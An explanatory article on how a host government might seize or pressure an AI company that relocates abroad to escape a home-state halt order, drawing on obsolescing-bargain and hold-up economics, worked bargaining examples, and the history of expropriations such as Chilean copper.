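# Host-state capture of AI projects that take refuge abroad

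## What is host-state capture of an AI project?

Host-state capture, or *capture* for short, occurs when an AI project moves abroad for shelter and the government there takes control of its model, chips or staff against the project's will. The government may seize them or pressure the project until it gives in. The *home state* is the country the project leaves or wants to leave, and the *host state* is the country that takes it in. A host state that lets the project do what its home state forbids is a *haven*.

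In the usual scenario, the project is responding to a *halt order*, a binding government order to stop or suspend AI development or access to a model. A government might issue one because, for example, it thinks a model would help attackers break into computers. If the project's leaders think the order is mistaken or ruinous, and another country invites them, they might move there. The host government, which had its own reasons for inviting them, would then have power over everything they brought.

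The closest real case of a halt order came on June 12, 2026, when the US government sent a letter telling Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics about the security concern and covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 export-control law that lets the department privately tell a company it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the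 Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this use unprecedented.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that users had both models back the next day. This is only a partial example of a halt order, because the controls lasted 18 days and restricted access to two finished models, not the training of new ones. Anthropic also complied and did not relocate, although Austria proposed that the European Union consider hosting the company, as reported in Aaj News' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

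### What the host would hold

According to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, a company that wanted to be free of the US government would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. A company that went abroad but kept renting computers from American cloud providers would still depend on firms that the US government can give orders to. So the more completely a project escapes its home state, the more of its resources it has to move abroad. Apart from money, a host would mainly want the model, the chips and the people.

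A trained AI model is an enormous collection of numbers called *weights*. During training, a program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the numbers slightly each time to improve the outputs. The final weights are stored in computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model on suitable chips, even without the company's permission. Unlike a company whose copper mine is seized, a company whose weights are copied still has its model, and it may not notice that a government has the model too. The copy keeps whatever behavior the company trained into it, including refusals to do certain kinds of work, so a host with military plans for the model might still need experts to change it.

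The *frontier* is the small group of the most capable models at any moment. Training them takes a plant on the scale of heavy industry, where a huge number of specialized chips run together and need power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) puts the electricity demand of large AI sites in gigawatts, each roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. A campus that the Emirati company G42 and several US firms planned for Abu Dhabi in 2025 would draw 5 gigawatts and could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. The largest cluster in the world at the time had 200,000 high-end chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that the biggest US technology companies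 will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of US GDP.

A frontier AI project is too large to hide or quietly relocate. Redwood Research points out that chip smugglers tend to work in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions of chips. In some parts of the United States, connecting a site to the grid takes years. Data centers are also easy to find, and in March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East. A host state that wanted to take over a data center on its own territory would need only its police.

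A host state that has a project's weights and chips still needs its researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab to argue that such labs have no settled recipe for a new owner to follow. Training runs disappoint, and someone has to work out why. Experiments succeed for reasons nobody can explain. Labs deal with this largely through *tacit knowledge*, or unwritten know-how, and a handful of specialists may hold the most important parts. Meta hired top researchers away from rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but when jhallard wrote in early 2026, it had still not rejoined the leading US labs.

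That is one insider's testimony, and the Meta example shows at least as much about how hard it is to assemble a team as about what any one person knows. Redwood Research is more doubtful, judging that memorized expertise would probably not be enough for a company that left its intellectual property behind. The two views are compatible, because a host with the files but not the people gets a model that becomes outdated, perhaps within months, while a host with the people but not the files gets a slow start. It is unclear how long this will hold, since jhallard also describes labs using their own models to speed up the programming that goes into the next ones. As models do more of the research, a captor needs the staff's cooperation less.

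### Seizure, forced access and detention

*Seizure* is the most obvious form of capture. Officials enter the data center, copy the weights and put in new managers, or the legislature passes a law that transfers the company to the state. Just Security's analysis of the 2025 Gulf deals mentions in passing that if AI became important enough, the Gulf states might "try to seize control of the chips". The US government backed those deals and could respond to a seizure by withholding export licences for more chips. A project that had fled its home state would have no friendly government to protect it in this way.

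Under *forced access*, the company remains nominally independent, but the host gets to use its model. The host might demand a copy of the weights, priority use of the company's chips, or a version of the model trained not to refuse requests. It may not need new laws, since governments often have powers to make companies on their soil disclose data or change how they operate, and Brookings notes that close allies have such powers too. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats a government's nationalization of its own labs as a continuum of control over who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release, with formal seizure only at the far end. The same description applies to a foreign lab under a host government.

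Forced access is hard to tell apart from cooperation. When the June order ended, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to its models, technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and a significant allocation of computing power for testing and research. Anthropic presents these commitments as building on nearly two years of joint work, and to a large extent they probably do. But it made them just after its two best models had been switched off for more than two weeks. A host state could politely ask a refugee project for the same things and get them. The test for capture has to be whether the project would have agreed if it had been free to walk away, and outsiders often won't be able to tell.

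*Detention of staff* covers anything the host does to stop researchers from leaving, from taking passports to making arrests. The mildest version, at least formally, is an *exit ban*, an official order that stops a person from leaving a country. Detention keeps researchers' tacit knowledge in the country, but it doesn't make them use it. In jhallard's invented scenario of a US government pressuring a lab, work suffers before anybody quits, as people stop working late, write defensive memos and take twice as long to deliver. Researchers who can't go home might behave differently from researchers who can change jobs. Fear can make people work, but it's less clear whether it makes them do good research.

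### Thieves and home governments

Capture is different from theft by outsiders, though both can end with a stranger running the model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quoted two researchers, Yusuf Mahmood of RAND and Konstantin Pilz, who expected weights to be harder to protect in data centers abroad. Their worry was mainly China stealing models from sites in the Gulf, where US intelligence would be less able to investigate. A thief of this kind has to break in and stay hidden, and the host may well be on the project's side, guarding the gate. In a capture the host is the one who comes through the gate, probably with a warrant. Better locks help a good deal against the thief and rather less against a government that can order the company to open them. (A host whose spies copy the weights in secret falls somewhere in between. Capture seems the better word, since the project can hardly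 report the matter to the local police.)

Control by the home state is also distinct from host-state capture, and in practice it comes first. Redwood Research argues that the US executive could easily stop a frontier company from leaving. Export rules already cover AI chips, and carrying them out of the country counts as an export. An emergency-powers law lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with foreigners. Neither route needs a vote in Congress, whereas taking over the company outright probably would, so the government could keep a lab in the country well before it could own it.

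If this is right, as it seems to be for the largest American companies, the textbook version of host-state capture may never begin, because the project would never get out of its home country. Less tidy versions remain possible. A company might already have much of its computing abroad when the order comes. The home state might have less reach than the United States, which can threaten chip makers and banks almost anywhere. Or a group of researchers might leave with their own savings and start again, which Redwood Research thinks the government probably couldn't prevent. These projects would arrive weaker, so they would be in a poor position to set terms with the host state.

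### Swapping one sovereign for another

A lab might want to leave a state to escape rules on developing or selling AI, or because it fears that its own government is about to nationalize it. A lab that fears nationalization could first get another state to grant it legal protection against expropriation, then move its hardware there, and perhaps its headquarters and staff as well.

The new host can nationalize the project too. States can take most property within their own territory unless they have bound themselves not to, and a host that promises not to take the project must itself keep that promise. If the project fails, the host gives up nothing by keeping its promise. If the project succeeds, keeping the promise means forgoing control of one of the most powerful AI systems in the world, located in the host's own territory. In the theory of foreign investment, a deal that turns in the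 host's favour once the investor has sunk its money is called an *obsolescing bargain*.

Something like this has happened once on a very small scale, to a company that stored data. From 2000 to 2008, HavenCo rented out server space, no questions asked, on Sealand, a platform off the English coast whose owners regard it as a sovereign principality. HavenCo told customers that no government could get at the servers. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann wrote in *And We Are Live at Ars Technica* (2012) that by avoiding governments HavenCo had exposed itself to Sealand's, which "nationalized" the company in 2003. According to a founder's account in Grimmelmann's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, advisers to Sealand's ruling family drew off money and meddled in the business, and the takeover began in earnest after that founder left the platform. HavenCo could not usefully sue in Sealand, where the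 monarch also headed the judiciary, and suing elsewhere would have meant conceding that other countries' courts had a say over Sealand, contrary to what it told customers.

HavenCo is a limited precedent. Sealand had a population in single digits, a German court had refused to recognize it as a state, and the founder said only that HavenCo was "probably effectively 'nationalized'". HavenCo also had few customers, so its case isn't evidence that success tempts a host. But the legal trap still applies to AI projects, because a project that goes abroad to escape its home state's law has a hard time asking that state's courts or diplomats for help when the host turns against it.

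### The evidence there is

No frontier AI project is reported to have fled a halt order and then been captured by its host, so any claim about such a case is an inference. Bargaining theory can explain why a host might turn against a project it took in, but not how often hosts do so. Evidence on frequency has to come from the record of oil companies, mines and other foreign investments, though an AI model, unlike a mine, can be copied. Recent AI cases each resemble this scenario in only one respect. The Gulf data centers put American chips on foreign soil, but with the US government's approval, and the June order applied to a frontier company that stayed in its home country.

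## Why does a host gain bargaining power once the project has arrived?

Raymond Vernon, who ran a Harvard research project on multinational companies, introduced the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). He was writing about companies that went to developing countries for minerals and oil. They signed favorable deals and spent heavily on mines and wells. Some years later, the government wanted different terms and was in a position to get them.

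Before it invests, a company can usually choose among several countries, or it has skills that the host lacks, so governments have to bid for it (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*). *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden 2000) describes "locational tournaments" in which governments compete to win a plant, offering inducements such as subsidies and tax cuts. The first terms are generous for other reasons too. Very few companies know how to bring a big mine or oil field into operation, and the terms allow heavily for the risk that it will fail (Moran 1974, *The Evolution of Concession Agreements in Underdeveloped Countries*). Officials may also know little about the industry or about international tax and accounting. If the mine then succeeds, the risk is gone and the terms look too generous.

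Once the project is built, the company has assets it can't take away, which gives the government leverage. The government also tends to like the deal less over time, especially if profits are higher than expected and go to a parent company abroad. As local firms learn the business, the host needs the foreign company less. The government then makes new demands, from higher taxes up to complete expropriation. In Eden's summary of Vernon's last book, governments ask the company, "What have you done for me lately?" Rich democracies do this too. According to *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990), Britain changed its basic tax rate on the North Sea several times, raising it from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982.

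A haven trying to attract an AI project would probably start the same way, by offering cheap power, quick permits and a promise not to interfere with the model. The project could use rival offers from other countries to get better terms. Once its chips are in the host's data centers and its staff have moved their families there, leaving might cost nearly as much as coming did, and the other offers may have lapsed. The project is locked in more or less on arrival. The learning in Vernon's account takes longer, because the host's engineers would have to acquire the staff's tacit knowledge.

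A company can slow the host's gain in bargaining power by bringing a stream of new investments, because a host that breaks the deal then loses the next investment (Eden and Molot 2002, *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*). An AI lab that produces a better model every few months has this advantage until the host can produce the next model itself. Tests of Vernon's theory have given mixed results, with manufacturers generally holding on to their negotiated terms better than mining companies did.

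### The hold-up problem

The same pattern can arise between private firms, so it doesn't depend on governments being greedier than other people. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate it with an imaginary deal between a printer and a publisher. The printer installs a press, and the publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use it. The press costs the printer $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the printer just breaks even.

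Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would bring the printer the equivalent of only $1,000 a day, and the only other publisher interested in using it where it stands would pay at most $3,500 a day. So the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut the payment to just above $3,500. The printer will accept because every other choice is worse, and will lose almost $2,000 a day compared with the original deal. A printer who expects this may never install the press, or may buy a cheaper one that is easier to move. Economists call this under-investment the *hold-up problem*. Klein and colleagues mentioned its application to unstable countries in a single footnote, where they called it "painfully obvious".

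The most a partner can take is the gap between what the asset earns under the deal and what the next-best customer would pay. In the printing-press example, that gap is $2,000 a day. It would grow to $3,000 without a second publisher, because the printer's only alternative would be to move the press. An AI project under a halt order might well be in that position. If only one country is willing to defy the home state, the project has no other host to turn to, and the host can push the project's return down to what it could save by leaving.

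Klein and colleagues add that the printer can do the same to the newspaper. A newspaper loses a lot of money if it misses a day's edition, so the printer can demand a higher price by threatening to pull out the press in breach of contract. Researchers could put similar pressure on the host by stopping work at a bad moment for it. Under this theory, whichever side has the worse alternatives after the investment will do worse than the original terms promised, and that side can be the host.

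Competition among havens helps the project get a good offer, but does much less to make the winner stick to it. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explains why. An asset is *specific* if moving it to another use or user destroys part of its value. There may be many bidders before anyone invests in specific assets, but afterward the investor and its partner largely have only each other to deal with. Sites, equipment and people can all be specific in this way, and some of the specificity builds up during the contract, as workers learn skills that are useful mainly where they are.

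Williamson says the usual remedies in business are long-term contracts backed by credible commitments or, if those won't do, common ownership, as when the publisher buys the press. Neither remedy works well against a state. A government can change the law that makes the contract enforceable, and a company can't buy the government, though the government can nationalize the company. Williamson expects that where commitments are missing, some investors will choose general-purpose assets over specialized ones and some deals will never happen. An AI project that chose general-purpose assets might rent computers by the month instead of building a campus.

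*Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) works out how much investment such fears prevent. In Grout's model, a firm invests in machinery and bargains over wages with a union, without a binding contract. The economist Roberts explains that the firm has already paid for the machinery by the time they settle wages, so the workers don't have to share the cost by accepting lower pay. Grout proved that if the union has any power, the firm invests less than it would under a binding contract. The firm behaves as though capital cost more than it does, and the extra cost grows with the union's power.

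If the two sides split the gains evenly, the effective cost in a simple version of this model is twice the purchase price minus the resale value. As a hypothetical example, a chip might cost $30,000 and fetch $10,000 if the project had to sell it and leave. The project would buy the chip only if it expected the chip to produce at least $50,000 of value, so it would pass up chips that would produce more than they cost but less than $50,000. If it could always resell its chips at full price, the effective cost would equal the purchase price and the project would no longer pass up these chips.

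Grout also found that, above a critical level of power, the union is worse off without binding contracts than with them. Presumably the firm then invests so little that a large share of the proceeds is worth less than a modest share would have been with more investment. A host that can take whatever it likes has the same problem, because investors know it can and so invest less.

### A worked example

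A standard way to put numbers on a bargain comes from the mathematician John Nash, whose approach Grout uses in a more general form. Each side first receives its *outside option*, which is what it would get if the bargain broke down. The two then split equally whatever value is left over:

project's share = its outside option + ½ × (total value − both outside options)

Eden and Molot similarly argue that each party's stakes in real negotiations depend on its next-best alternative if the talks deadlock.

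The following numbers are illustrative. An AI project would produce a value of 100 in the haven. Moving there costs 40, which the project can't recover. After arrival, its outside option is 10, the value it could salvage by leaving again. The host's outside option is 0, because it can't run the project without the staff. That leaves 90 to split equally, so the project gets 10 + 45 = 55 and the host gets 45.

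This calculation leaves out the moving cost of 40, because the project has already spent it whether or not the talks succeed. Subtracting it leaves the project with a gain of 15. If staying home under the halt order is worth 20, the project stays home. This is a waste, since moving would create 100 − 40 = 60 in total, three times what the project is worth at home. The host also loses, because it gets nothing instead of 45.

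The split depends heavily on when the two sides bargain. If they could sign a binding contract before the move, they would be dividing the net value of 60, and the project's outside option would be the 20 it can have at home. By the same formula, the project would end up with 20 + 20 = 40 after moving costs, so the contract would give it 80 of the 100 and leave 20 for the host. If they bargain after arrival, the project gets only 55. The host gains the other 25 because the project has already paid to move.

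Suppose the host could seize the project and run it alone for a value of 60. (Whether any host could do so with an AI lab is a separate question.) Its outside option rises from 0 to 60, and only 30 is left to split. The project gets 10 + 15 = 25, which is a loss of 15 after moving costs, and the host gets 75. The staff still run the project and the company still owns it, but the project gets 30 less because the host could do without them. Capture by pressure can therefore be as serious as capture by force, and it is much less visible.

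The first result is fairly sensitive to the numbers. The project would get 60 and break even with staying home if its outside option after arrival were 20 instead of 10, or if it negotiated slightly better and won 56 percent of the surplus instead of half. A harsher halt order would also change the result, since a project worth only 10 at home would move for 15. The second result is much less sensitive. A host that can get 60 alone will never settle for less, so the project can't get more than 40 however well it negotiates, and 40 only covers the cost of the move.

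A binding promise would solve the problem in both versions. If the host guarantees the project 60, the project nets 20, the same as at home, and any larger guarantee makes moving the better choice. The host would keep up to 40 instead of nothing, so both sides want the promise before the move. After the move, the host can reopen the talks and get 45 in the first version or 75 in the second. The project can work this out in advance, so it doesn't come unless the promise is binding.

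The project lacks a *credible commitment* from the host, which is a promise the host will still have reason to keep after the project arrives. The minister who invites the project may be sincere, but the project has to rely on what the government will want three years later, perhaps under a different minister.

### When a host has reason to keep its word

Companies invest in countries that could seize everything they own, so at least some hosts must have a reason to keep their promises. Klein and colleagues observed that business partners often rely less on courts than on the threat of taking future business elsewhere. Thomas and Worrall built a model of foreign investment around this threat.

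Each year in the model, the company decides how much to invest, and luck then determines how much the investment yields. The host can take the payment the two sides agreed on, or it can confiscate the whole year's output. No court can stop it, but if it confiscates, the company never invests there again. A deal is *self-enforcing* if both sides always do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it. For the host, today's payment plus the present value of all future payments must be at least as large as the output it could seize today.

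Let *h* be the payment the host receives every year, and let δ (delta) be its *discount factor*, the value it puts today on one unit that will arrive next year. A patient government has a δ close to 1. The whole stream of payments is then worth *h* + δ*h* + δ²*h* and so on, which adds up to *h*/(1 − δ). The host keeps its word as long as

*h*/(1 − δ) ≥ the gain from seizure

Suppose the host receives 10 a year, has a discount factor of 0.9, and could gain 60 by seizing the project. Keeping its promise not to seize is worth 10/0.1 = 100, so the host keeps it. Now add a 30 percent chance each year that the relationship will end for some other reason. Next year's payment arrives only 70 percent of the time, so the effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Keeping the promise is now worth 10/0.37, or about 27, so the host does better by seizing the project, even though neither the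 yearly payment nor the gain from seizure has changed. With these numbers, the host breaks the promise once the yearly chance of an ending exceeds about 7 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, the project would have to pay the host more than 22 a year to prevent seizure.

A project in exile may well have a shorter horizon than a copper mine. The home state might lift its halt order within weeks, as the US government did with its June order to Anthropic, and the project might then go home. The project might also fall behind its rivals and have little left to offer, or the home state might cut off its supply of chips. The prospect of going home strengthens the project's bargaining position by improving its outside option, but it also makes seizure more attractive to the host, because the payments may soon stop.

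The problem is worse when the relationship has a known end. In the last year the host has no future payments to lose, so it confiscates, and the company, expecting this, doesn't invest that year. The same reasoning then applies to the year before, and to each earlier year, so the company never invests at all. Something similar could happen if a host expected AI models to take over AI research by a certain date, after which it would no longer need the project's staff.

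The 60 in this example departs from the basic model, in which the host can't run the project alone and can seize only one year's output. Thomas and Worrall note that a host able to run the project less efficiently would gain more from seizure, but that the analysis would keep the same form. The company's threat to leave forever is also less credible because both sides might profit from starting again after a seizure, and a host that expects forgiveness has less to fear. Thomas and Worrall found that self-enforcing deals can still work in this case, but they need a more patient host. In one of their examples, the efficient level of investment requires a discount factor of at least 0.71, compared with 0.5 if the company would stay away for good.

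### Why investors start small

Thomas and Worrall show that a company can do better by starting with a low investment and postponing the host's payments than by keeping its investment low enough every year that the host is never tempted to seize it. If the host cares only about the total present value, it doesn't mind waiting for a suitably larger payment. As the postponed payments come closer, the host has more to lose from a seizure, so the company can safely invest more. Investment therefore starts small and rises in steps, never falling, and the host receives little or nothing until investment is close to its peak.

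In one of their examples, good and bad years are equally likely, a bad year yields nothing, and the discount factor is seven-eighths. Their formulas imply that the company starts with about 26 percent of the efficient investment, meaning the amount it would choose if seizure were impossible. It invests 43 percent after one good year, 70 percent after a second, and the full amount after a third. Bad years don't change how much it invests. A good year gives the host more to confiscate, so the company has to promise it more in the future, and the bigger promise supports a bigger investment. The host gets its first payment in the third good year.

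The host's share rises over time in this model, as it does in Vernon's pattern, but here both sides agreed to the increase at the start, so nobody has broken a promise. Tax holidays, which exempt a new investor from taxes for the first few years, fit the same logic. A haven that asks for more in year five than in year one may be carrying out the original deal, so rising demands alone aren't proof of capture.

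Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the model predicts. Thomas and Worrall cite research on the chemical and petrochemical industries, where planners accepted worse engineering and higher costs so they could stage their investments and have something new to offer when the host pressed them. They also mention Imperial Oil, which cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy program. The company later resumed the project in six stages because, an executive explained, it wanted to be sure the incentives were still there.

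An AI project could try the same thing by sending its chips in batches and its researchers in small groups. The weights are harder to send in stages, because anyone who copies the file has the whole model on the first day. The project could bring an older model first and keep its best one elsewhere, if it still had a place to do so. Imperial Oil could leave its money in the bank between stages, but a project under a halt order would have to leave its remaining chips and staff within reach of the government it is trying to escape. That government might see the first shipment and block the second. A project that does get out is therefore likely to move as much as it can at once, which gives the host the most to seize before the two have any history of keeping promises to each other.

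## How often have hosts turned on foreign investors?

Governments in developing countries have expropriated foreign companies several hundred times since 1960, mostly in the 1970s. *Expropriation* means that a state takes private property, with or without compensation. None of the companies was an AI lab, so the record gives only a rough idea of how often a haven might turn on a project it took in.

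Kobrin (1980), in *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs*, began the count of forced divestments in less developed countries (LDCs) that later researchers extended. Kobrin counted the forced divestment of any number of firms in a single industry, country and year as one act. Counting firms instead would have made Sri Lanka's takeover of 233 tea estates look far bigger than Chile's takeover of one giant copper company. But nobody can work out from the number of acts how much property changed hands. Complete figures were virtually impossible to get even for American property, according to *Nationalizations and Expropriations of U.S. Direct Private Foreign Investment*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

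Jensen, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *Crisis and contract breach*, used records for 80 developing countries from 1971 to 2006, which contain 439 expropriations:

| Period | Expropriations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | 205 | 51 |
| 1975–79 | 170 | 34 |
| 1980–89 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 1990–99 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 2000–06 | 25 | 3.6 |

Half of these expropriations took place in Africa and a third in Latin America. In the early 1970s, the average country expropriated about once every year and a half. From 1980 on, the average was about once every 34 years.

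The averages hide how few regimes carried out most of the expropriations. Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reported 598 acts of expropriation between 1960 and 1985, and traced 374 of them to just 28 of more than 300 regimes. The other regimes averaged fewer than one act each. The 28 took foreign firms in every major sector, from banking to manufacturing. Under the other regimes, mining and petroleum were the most exposed industries, and Jensen and colleagues cite research showing that governments take oil and mineral assets more often when prices are high.

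### The wave of the 1970s

Kennedy found that 19 of the 28 regimes came to power through coups, revolutions or violent anticolonial struggles, and most governed countries where foreigners dominated banking, minerals or oil. The new leaders often thought their predecessors had no right to rule, so they saw no reason to honour contracts those predecessors had signed. Many wanted the foreigners out as an end in itself, even though mass expropriation usually hurt the economy.

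If Kennedy is right, much of the 1970s wave of expropriations had little to do with the obsolescing bargain. A revolutionary government may seize a project even when the likely losses would deter a government that weighs them against the gains. For an AI project, a change of regime in the haven could matter more than anything in the original deal.

Studies disagree on whether political instability predicts expropriation. One study found that internal violence was one of the main predictors. In *Reassessing the link between political stability and expropriation propensity*, Minor later tried to reproduce this result for the same fifty countries and found that violence explained at most 6.5 percent of the variation. Internal violence had fallen from the previous decade in 35 of the countries. But Minor's measure combined armed attacks, assassinations and deaths, so a quick coup with few casualties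 would barely affect it.

Minor thought economic trouble was the more likely cause, since unstable export earnings were the strongest predictor in the earlier study. In Jensen and colleagues' model, by contrast, a financial crisis cut expropriations by 54 percent the following year, and a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cut them by 39 percent. Both findings could be true, because a country that depends on volatile copper earnings may expropriate more than its neighbours over a decade yet leave investors alone in the year it needs a loan.

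Kennedy summarizes Kobrin's four explanations for why the wave ended. Governments had already nationalized most foreign mines and oil fields by 1976. Memories of colonial rule were fading. Officials had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they had less need to own them. And after the oil shocks, many countries badly needed foreign capital. Kennedy objects that Iran was very good at regulating foreign companies and still seized them on a massive scale in 1979–80, after its revolution.

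Only the second and fourth of these explanations would make a haven safer for an AI project. A shortage of mines left to seize does not protect a new data center, and a government that can get what it wants through regulation may still end up in control of the project.

### Copper in Chile

The standard case of an obsolescing bargain is Chilean copper, the subject of Moran's *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1975). Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran the largest mines and at first had nearly all the advantage. Chile received 16 percent of their pre-tax profits in 1930, according to Moran's *Nuevo trato a las materias primas*. Its share rose to 28 percent in 1940, 58 percent in 1950 and 69 percent in 1955.

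Chile's gains were uneven. *Expropriation Without Compensation* (Edwards, 2025) describes a 1955 law that replaced a flat 65 percent tax on profits with a sliding scale, from 75 percent for companies whose output stayed low to 50 percent for those that doubled it. Chile wanted more copper, so the companies could still get better terms by offering to produce it. Production rose, and Chile's share of profits had fallen to 65 percent by 1960.

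In 1967, Kennecott sold the Chilean state 51 percent of El Teniente, the world's largest underground copper mine. It kept the management contract and lent the new joint venture $80 million to expand. Anaconda refused to sell. But the copper price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, and left-wing politicians argued that full nationalization would have kept the whole windfall in Chile. Anaconda gave in in 1969 and sold 51 percent of its two main mines, plus a quarter of another, for $197 million in government bonds. That was roughly two and a half years of profits on the stake in the main mines.

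Norman Gall, writing in *Dissent*, argued that these deals only added to the pressure for nationalization. Salvador Allende won the 1970 presidential election after promising to take over the mines completely. Allende's lawyers chose a constitutional amendment over an ordinary law because an amendment would automatically cancel the legal assurances in the joint-venture contracts. Congress approved the amendment unanimously in July 1971, although the conservatives wanted reasonably fair terms for the owners.

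Chile's government offered to pay the mines' book value, meaning their value in the companies' accounts, minus "excessive profits". It counted as excessive any profit since 1955 above 12 percent of book value a year. By this formula, Anaconda and Kennecott owed Chile some $400 million. Edwards considers the method flawed, partly because it made no allowance for the risk of expropriation. Investors who think a government might seize their mine want a higher return to make up for that risk, and Chile used the higher return to justify not paying them. Edwards finds that relatively minor corrections would have produced some compensation.

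The companies lost their mines even though the US government spent $8 million on Allende's opponents between 1970 and 1973. *Multinationals and the State* (Kurien 2006), a master's thesis on the bargaining, concludes that the companies could not defend their interests against the state.

Moran argues that copper companies were so exposed because the advantage in an industry goes to whoever controls the stage that is hardest for newcomers to enter, which in copper is the mine. For bananas, that stage is shipping and distribution, so United Fruit could sell plantations to local growers, buy fruit from them when it needed more, and leave them to bear the losses in bad years. Bolivia nationalized its tin mines after its 1952 revolution, but it still had to send its complex ores to smelters in England and Texas that the former owners controlled.

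### Factories

Manufacturers have generally done better than mining companies. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. It measured the outcome of each subsidiary's bargain with the host government by the share that the parent company owned, which is reasonable because many governments were pushing for local ownership. In one survey it cites, 57 percent of companies in joint ventures in developing countries gave government pressure as a motive, compared with 17 percent in developed countries.

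Kobrin found that bargaining power shaped outcomes, as it had in mining, but didn't automatically shift toward the host. It could shift if the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the company's operations elsewhere. If the technology kept changing and the factory belonged to a global network, the company's position weakened very slowly and might even improve. A government that seized a plant making gearboxes for the company's car factories abroad, for example, might have no other buyer for them.

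A third of the observations came from Brazil and Mexico, although the results hardly changed when Kobrin adjusted for this. More seriously, Kobrin compared subsidiaries with one another instead of following them over time. Some companies may have owned a large share only because they arrived before the rules changed. Most foreign food processors in Mexico, for example, were there before a 1973 law generally limited foreign ownership to 49 percent.

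In *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, Vachani (1995) did follow manufacturers over time, in India, and found that their bargains decayed over the fifteen years after the government passed restrictive legislation. American companies kept a smaller share of their original ownership than British and other European ones. Some factors that explained how much a company owned at a given moment were less important, or worked differently, in explaining how much it kept. This weakens Kobrin's result as evidence about decay, although Vachani studied only one country, whose government was deliberately reducing foreign ownership. Most likely, changing technology protects a company from gradual decay but protects it much less from a government that has decided to act.

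### Is the theory out of date?

By the 2000s, many scholars of international business thought the obsolescing bargain was no longer a useful model. In many cases, multinationals had kept their bargaining power, and governments were now competing for them. *Has the obsolescing bargain obsolesced?* (Wint, 2005) cites a United Nations finding that 95 percent of the changes to countries' investment policies between 1991 and 2002 made those policies more liberal.

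Eden, Lenway and Schuler proposed a *political bargaining model* to replace Vernon's. In their model, a company and a government bargain over one policy after another for as long as the company operates, rather than striking one big deal that then decays. The company can use political resources such as lobbying and local allies. Kobrin had already pointed to research on car and drug companies whose local alliances limited what governments could do to them. A newly arrived AI project would have few such allies, apart from the officials who invited it.

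Governments that welcome new investors may still treat existing ones badly, and disputes over infrastructure continued. *The Obsolescing Bargain Redux*, a Stanford University study, covers private power plants, usually with foreign investors, that sold electricity to public grids in developing countries. Investment in these plants boomed in the 1990s, spread to more than fifty countries and collapsed after the Asian financial crisis. Results for investors varied widely. The crisis explains some of the collapse, but Jensen and colleagues also describe governments rewriting power and water contracts during crises to keep household bills from rising.

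Jensen and colleagues also describe an airport terminal that the Philippine government expropriated in 2002 from owners including the German company Fraport. The country urgently needed the terminal, but it stood unused for years while the government struggled to finish it and courts considered whether the seizure was legal. More than a decade later, the case was still putting investors off other projects.

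Kennedy warned in 1992 that expropriation could return if foreigners regained control of sensitive industries through privatization. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, thought a return unlikely in the near future, and was closer to the truth about the 1990s. Expropriations picked up slightly after that, but never came close to the level of the 1970s. The best-known recent example is Venezuela's seizure of foreign oil projects.

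Hosts can also harm investors without openly expropriating their assets. In a 2012 survey by the World Bank's political-risk insurer, 9 percent of executives said they had experienced expropriation in the past three years, while 37 percent said they had experienced a breach of contract. So Vernon's theory looks wrong if it means that all bargains decay, but it still describes a real danger for companies with expensive assets they can't move.

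### Data centers and research teams

A data center is as hard to move as a mine or a power plant, so the lessons of Chilean copper apply fairly well, especially that unexpected profits tend to prompt new demands and that selling the host government a share may not satisfy it. Power plants are a weaker comparison because governments often break power contracts to keep bills down for local voters, whereas an AI project might sell mainly to customers abroad. Voters could still resent a data center that competes with them for electricity.

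A host that seized a data center would also control only one stage of the industry. To stay at the frontier, it would still need foreign chips and the researchers, much as Bolivia still needed the smelters for its tin ore. A host content with the model it had seized would need the chips and researchers less.

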